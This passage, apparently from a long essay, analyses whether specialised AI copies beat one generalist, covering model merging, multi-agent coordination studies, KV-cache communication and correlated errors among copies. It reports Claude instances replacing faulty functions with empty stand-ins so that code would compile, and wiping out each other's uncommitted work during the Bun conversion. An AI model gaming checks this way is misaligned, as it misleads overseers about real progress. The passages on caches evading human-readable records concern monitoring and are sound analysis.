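All three remedies protect or extend skills in a student that has learned mathematics. Wang and colleagues did not report trying them on tasks that combine two skills, so the weakness that matters most for merging still has no tested remedy. The obvious next step is to train the student on combined tasks, but twelve specialities already make 66 pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

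### How merging affects each view

Merging is the strongest support for the view that one generalist is enough, because if a single model can match five specialists on average, there is less reason to keep the specialists. This is a problem for the argument that specialised copies let an AI escape the tradeoff, since that argument also relies on merging. The better merging works, the less the copies need to differ, and a group of identical generalists would be enough.

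The capacity of a single network could still limit merging. Five or twelve fields are far fewer than the number of human professions, and scores from a verifier add little new information to a network. Merging hundreds of copies that had each learned thousands of new facts would be a much harder test. If one network couldn't hold everything the copies had learned, a developer could keep the specialists as adapters, but would again need a way to choose the right one for each request.

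In these tests, a single model was usually not much worse at each skill than the best specialist. Hanson had predicted that the version of an emulation that did best on average might be much worse at each task than the best specialist. The results closest to his prediction were for web search in MiMo-V2-Flash and for instruction following after weight merging or joint training.

Patel's firm needs more than a merger at the end of training. Xiaomi suggests repeating the process, using the merged student as the starting point for stronger specialists, which then teach the next student. That would be close to Patel's cycle, but each round would be a planned training run with a prepared set of questions for every field. A copy working as a consultant therefore couldn't use this process to pass on something useful by the next day.

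Repeated merging could also accumulate faults. Hidden traits pass most easily from teacher to student when the two share a base model, as the specialists and students do. Wu and colleagues found that merging caused no loss in factual recall or the reading of long documents, but their tests would not detect a change in values. A safety specialist may help, but on mathematics questions the student learns from the mathematics specialist, so it could still pick up that specialist's faults.

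Drexler's separately built specialists are much harder to merge, because adding up weight changes from unrelated models isn't useful. The kind of distillation described here requires the specialist's probability for each token, and it is simplest when teacher and student divide text into tokens the same way. Wang and colleagues chose their outside teachers partly for this reason. If a hospital sold its cardiology model's answers but kept the probabilities private, competitors could only train their models to imitate the answers, which causes more forgetting. A company that makes all its own specialists has access to their probabilities.

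## Whether copies work together more cheaply than human specialists

Skills that stay in separate copies help with a large project only if the copies can work together. A group of copies may cost less than a team of people and still waste more of its effort. For example, people might do a project for $100,000 plus another $100,000 for coordination. If copies could do the same work for $10,000 and spent $30,000 on coordination, the project would cost a fifth as much. Coordination would take up three quarters of the copies' budget but only half of the people's, so the saving would come entirely from cheap labour.

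To see how much coordination costs, one can compare a group of copies with a single copy on the same budget.

### Groups and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did six kinds of task, alone or in one of four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and set-up. Every set-up had the same tools and the same total amount of reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the agents in a team had to divide that amount among themselves.

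In an *independent* team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A *central* team has an orchestrator that divides the task and checks the results. In a *peer* team, all the agents debate one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other directly.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change |
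|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (central) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | +9.2% (peer) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peer) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (central) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

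The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, working together made almost no difference (−0.3%).

Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news, another can read a company's filings, and a third can read reports on its operations, before the orchestrator combines what they found. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centrally coordinated team sent one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

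These agents had no careers to protect and needed no years of training, yet they still did much worse when they divided work that had to be done in order. This supports the economists' view that some losses from coordination come from the work itself.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each kind of team added to the work. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Set-up | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate | Error amplification |
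|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peer | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

A central team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent to do about equally well, though the success rates seem to leave out software repair and command-line work. When the total is fixed at 4,800 tokens, more communication between agents leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent has about 670 tokens per turn, a central team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110.

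The last column, error amplification, is the extra work that failures between agents cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from transcripts. Independent teams scored 17.2, but this does not mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, which is only 1.18 times as often. The measure is also hard to interpret because the paper records no coordination failures in independent teams, which don't coordinate. Error amplification did not by itself predict success once the statistical model accounted for the other measurements.

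Checking still seems to help. Central teams left out relevant context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. But the independent design is especially weak because it doesn't take a vote, whereas a firm seeking several opinions would at least compare them.

Kim and colleagues recorded misread messages, conflicting assignments and disagreements about the state of the task at a rate of 1.8% in central teams, 3.2% in peer teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The low rates in central and peer teams give some support to Patel's prediction of almost no miscommunication. The hybrid rate suggests that a complicated arrangement can confuse even agents that share a model.

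### When another agent stops helping

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A better agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to correct, while the overhead of consulting them stays the same.

The office tasks are one exception to the 45% rule. A single agent already completed 62.9% of them, and a peer team still did slightly better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results on the same benchmark, a single agent's success rate still predicted how well teams would do, but they could no longer confirm that a high rate makes extra agents harmful. On software repair and command-line work, the 45% rule did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

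If the rule holds, it supports the view that one generalist is enough, because more tasks rise above the threshold with each new model. But people may respond by attempting harder tasks, which a single agent will often fail.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the number of agents in a team roughly triples the total number of turns. They concluded that teams of more than three or four agents spread a fixed budget too thin. However, they fitted the curve to averages for the five set-ups, each with at most four agents, so it doesn't separate the effect of team size from the effect of how the team is organised. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

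Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, let the budget grow instead. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including a shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build each application. The minimum at around eight agents means that adding an agent used fewer tokens than the team's average per agent up to that size, and more beyond it. Tokens per agent doesn't measure the quality of the application or the time it took to build.

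They then designed a team with fixed roles and a coordinator, modelled on the surgical team that Brooks recommended for programming. The team produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other multi-agent systems, but it took longer, perhaps because so much had to pass through the coordinator.

The teams in the experiments by Kim and colleagues contained no trained specialists, which is the experiments' biggest gap as a test of the escape argument. Team members differed at most in their role instructions and, in a few tests, in the general model they ran on. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the experiments measured the coordination cost λ but left out most of the gain from specialising. A copy trained in surgery and a copy trained in law might be worth combining, even with the same overhead, if neither could do the other's part of the job.

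### Three large jobs

Holding total computation fixed also leaves out the main practical reason for using a group, which is to apply more computation to a problem than one instance can use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research and typically sends three to five others to search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, the system beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies between agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

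According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a similar test of web search, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens, and the comparison can't separate this from the benefit of dividing the work. But dividing the work also helps make the extra token use possible, because a single agent eventually fills its working memory, while each new agent starts with an empty one.

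Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did, as Cherny would expect.

The early versions started 50 agents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" and said little else, one agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others did the same research on supply chains in 2025. The agents understood the request, but the lead agent hadn't told them who should do what. Anthropic got better results once the lead agent gave each of the others a goal, a format, suitable sources and clear limits on its task.

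In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without a lead agent. A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. An instance claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, which stopped the others from taking the same task. The instances often made conflicting changes to the same code, but they could generally resolve the conflicts themselves.

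While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each instance could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work, so they achieved no more than one instance would have.

Carlini got round this with GCC, an established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of Linux and left a random selection of files to the new compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to involve those files, so the instances could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them. The solution depended on already having a finished compiler. Wing and engine specialists working on a new aircraft have no finished version of it in which to test their parts one at a time.

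The resulting compiler has about 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three kinds of processor. It still needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 machines, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end of development, new features frequently broke old ones.

The largest of the three jobs was converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, writes on Bun's website that he used up to 64 instances of Claude at once. When fixing compiler errors, they worked in groups of four: one instance fixed the error, two looked for reasons the fix was wrong, and one applied their corrections.

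At first the instances interfered with each other's work. About two minutes after the main run started, one of them set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another restored them and a third wiped out uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the instances between four separate copies of the code. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

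| | Research system | C compiler | Bun conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | One lead agent and usually three to five others | 16 | Up to 64 |
| Time | Minutes | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | About 15 times the tokens of a chat | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Division of work | The lead agent assigns parts of the question | Instances claim tasks in a shared folder | A fixed workflow hands out files, errors and failing tests |
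| Checks | A separate agent matches claims to sources | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Two reviewers per change, the Rust compiler and a million test assertions |
| Human role | Engineers write the instructions and study failures | Carlini designs the tests and restructures the work | Sumner monitors most of the run and corrects the workflow |

The two programming costs are what an outside customer would have paid for the tokens. They leave out Carlini's and Sumner's time, which was probably essential. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment around the instances. Before the conversion began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and had it write down the rules. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

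Many of the hardest joint decisions had also been made before either job started. People settled long ago what a C compiler should do, and Bun's existing code specified how nearly every part should behave and fit with the rest. A group designing a new product would have to agree on these things as it worked.

### Comparisons with human teams

*The Rustification of Bun* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have taken a full year to convert Bun. Three engineers at $200,000 each would cost $600,000. The tokens cost a little more than a quarter of that, and the conversion took 11 days. The converted version is in use. Willison examined his own installation of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it runs on the Rust version.

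Carlini says $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, let alone with a team. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is good for two weeks' work, but it means the 16 instances together fell well short of the best human compiler specialists.

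These are estimates, and the first two come from employees of the company that sells the model. Nobody timed human teams on the same jobs. The estimates are good evidence that groups of copies can already do some large programming jobs faster and more cheaply than people, but much weaker evidence that copies coordinate more efficiently, because cheap labour would produce the same result. To separate the effects of coordination and cheap labour, someone would have to record how much of each team's effort went into dividing, explaining and repairing work.

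### Exchanging internal representations

Copies might coordinate better if they didn't have to use words. Patel imagined them passing their internal representations directly to one another, and researchers have begun to try this.

The most common method uses the *key-value cache*. As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. To choose each new word, it compares its current state with the keys to identify the relevant earlier tokens, then uses their values. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that an instance given another's cache can continue as if it had processed the other's text itself, and lists nine methods that work this way.

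One of them, LatentMAS, passes the whole cache from agent to agent. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that, without further training, this consistently improved accuracy over exchanging text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the exchange as "lossless".

That description is right in a limited sense. The receiver gets exactly the numbers that the sender computed. But if two instances have the same weights, the receiver could compute the same cache by reading the same text from the beginning, so sending the cache saves time but adds no information. It does give the receiver more information than a summary would, or than text that leaves out part of the sender's reasoning.

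A cache can contain reasoning that never became text. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents run on the same model. The first three reason by feeding the output of the model's last layer back into it instead of choosing words. Each adds its cache to those of the agents before it, and only the fourth writes an answer. Because the agents work one after another and each inherits everything so far, together they closely resemble a single instance that follows four sets of instructions in turn. They avoid the usual coordination problems largely by giving up the advantages of separate agents, which can work at the same time and have their own working memories.

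Caches are also large. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number. That makes about 131 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 10,000-token report takes up 1.3 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for the report itself. *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in the cache, but the exchange is then no longer lossless.

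Even identical copies have trouble sharing caches, because the numbers stored for a token depend on everything before it. The same sentence produces a different cache after a surgeon's instructions than after a lawyer's. *KVCOMM* (2025) estimates a correction for this difference, which lets agents reuse each other's caches. With three agents, it made processing the input about 6.7 times as fast, but the paper presents this as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

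Fine-tuning adds a deeper problem because it may change what the numbers in a cache represent. A copy trained for surgery has the same architecture as the original, so it can still load the original's cache, but it may compute the wrong scores from it. Suppose the original stores a word x as 3x and searches for it with 2y, so the match scores 6xy. After training, a copy might store 6x and search with y. Its own matches still score 6xy, so it behaves as before, but when it searches the original's cache, it multiplies 3x by y and gets half the intended score.

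Real training wouldn't change the numbers so neatly, and a small adapter might do little damage. But copies can become worse at reading each other's caches without becoming worse at reading each other's words. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to agents that run on the same model, to keep their representations aligned. Copies specialised by instructions and notes avoid this problem because their weights stay identical.

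A trained converter can help when models have different weights. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that another can use. Pairs of different models connected this way were about 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast. So even Drexler's separately built specialists might exchange caches directly. But if every pair of fifty specialists needed a converter in each direction, developers would have to train 2,450 of them, and retrain 98 whenever one specialist changed, whereas exchanging text requires none.

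Text also leaves a record that a supervisor can read, whereas a cache is a mass of numbers. Someone could tamper with a cache on its way between agents, so *KVMARK* adds a hidden mark that breaks if anyone alters the cache. The mark would reveal tampering, but not a harmful idea that the sender put in the cache.

Faster exchange would probably still reduce coordination overhead. Kim and colleagues expect that it might change their results, since their agents communicated in text. But faster exchange would not have helped Carlini's 16 instances, which were all stuck on the same bug and had no useful information to exchange. It also would not have determined which research agent should study 2021.

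### Errors that copies share

Drexler's point that independent checks depend on differences between systems can be put in numbers. Suppose n judges score a piece of work, and each judge's error has variance σ². If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average score is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The (1 − ρ)/n term shrinks as the number of judges grows. The ρ term comes from error that the judges share, so adding more judges does not remove it. The table gives the remaining variance as a percentage of one judge's.

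| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are together slightly less accurate than two independent ones. This matters for the escape argument because copies are cheap. A developer can easily afford a hundred judges instead of ten, but at that correlation the extra ninety reduce the variance of the average judgment by less than 5% of one judge's variance.

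The formula also assumes that the judges' errors average out to zero. If every copy overrates confident writing by five points, their average score for it will be five points too high, no matter how many copies there are.

Something similar happens when reviewers look for bugs. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs. If their misses are independent, 4% of the bugs will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% will get past both, three times as many.

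Early agents in Anthropic's research system shared a fault. Human testers noticed that they consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Doubling the number of agents would only have brought back more of the same websites. Anthropic reduced the problem by adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions.

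Copies may also judge their own work too leniently. Sumner observed that an instance that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a human programmer is. He therefore had separate instances review the code, gave them only the changes and not the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. One found a bug that would have made Bun free the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible.

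So reviewers with the author's weights can catch some of its mistakes, as long as they don't start from its reasoning. But when instances began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner had to give the reviewers a new rule, which suggests that they hadn't been reliably rejecting the stand-ins. How often reviewers miss a fault depends on ρ, which a developer can estimate by having several copies judge work whose faults are already known.

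Exchanging caches could make shared errors worse. A reviewer that receives the cache of the copy that wrote the code also receives the reasoning that led that copy to judge the code correct. Copies that share more of their reasoning are less able to check one another's work.

Supporters of copying can reply that specialisation restores diversity. A copy trained to find security flaws should notice different things from one trained to write fast code, though both may keep mistakes inherited from the original. A developer can also add models from other suppliers, which can help even if their judgments are noisier. If two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their judgments leaves 75% of the error variance of a single copy. Replacing one copy with a model whose errors are uncorrelated with the remaining copy's does just as well, even if the new model's errors have twice the variance,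 since (1 + 2)/4 is also 75%.

Mixing models can hurt performance when they have to work closely together. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web-search task. Mixed central teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed peer teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger members. Central teams benefited more from strong workers than from a strong orchestrator, which fits Drexler's idea of an orchestrator that relies on other models for depth.

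Those teams were dividing up a search, which takes a lot of communication. Reviewing finished work takes much less, because the reviewer needs only the work and the standard it has to meet. A developer could therefore use copies of one model to do a job and another maker's model to review it, with little extra coordination. Where possible, the developer could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model. GCC and Bun's test suite were useful partly because there was no reason to expect them to share Claude's mistakes.
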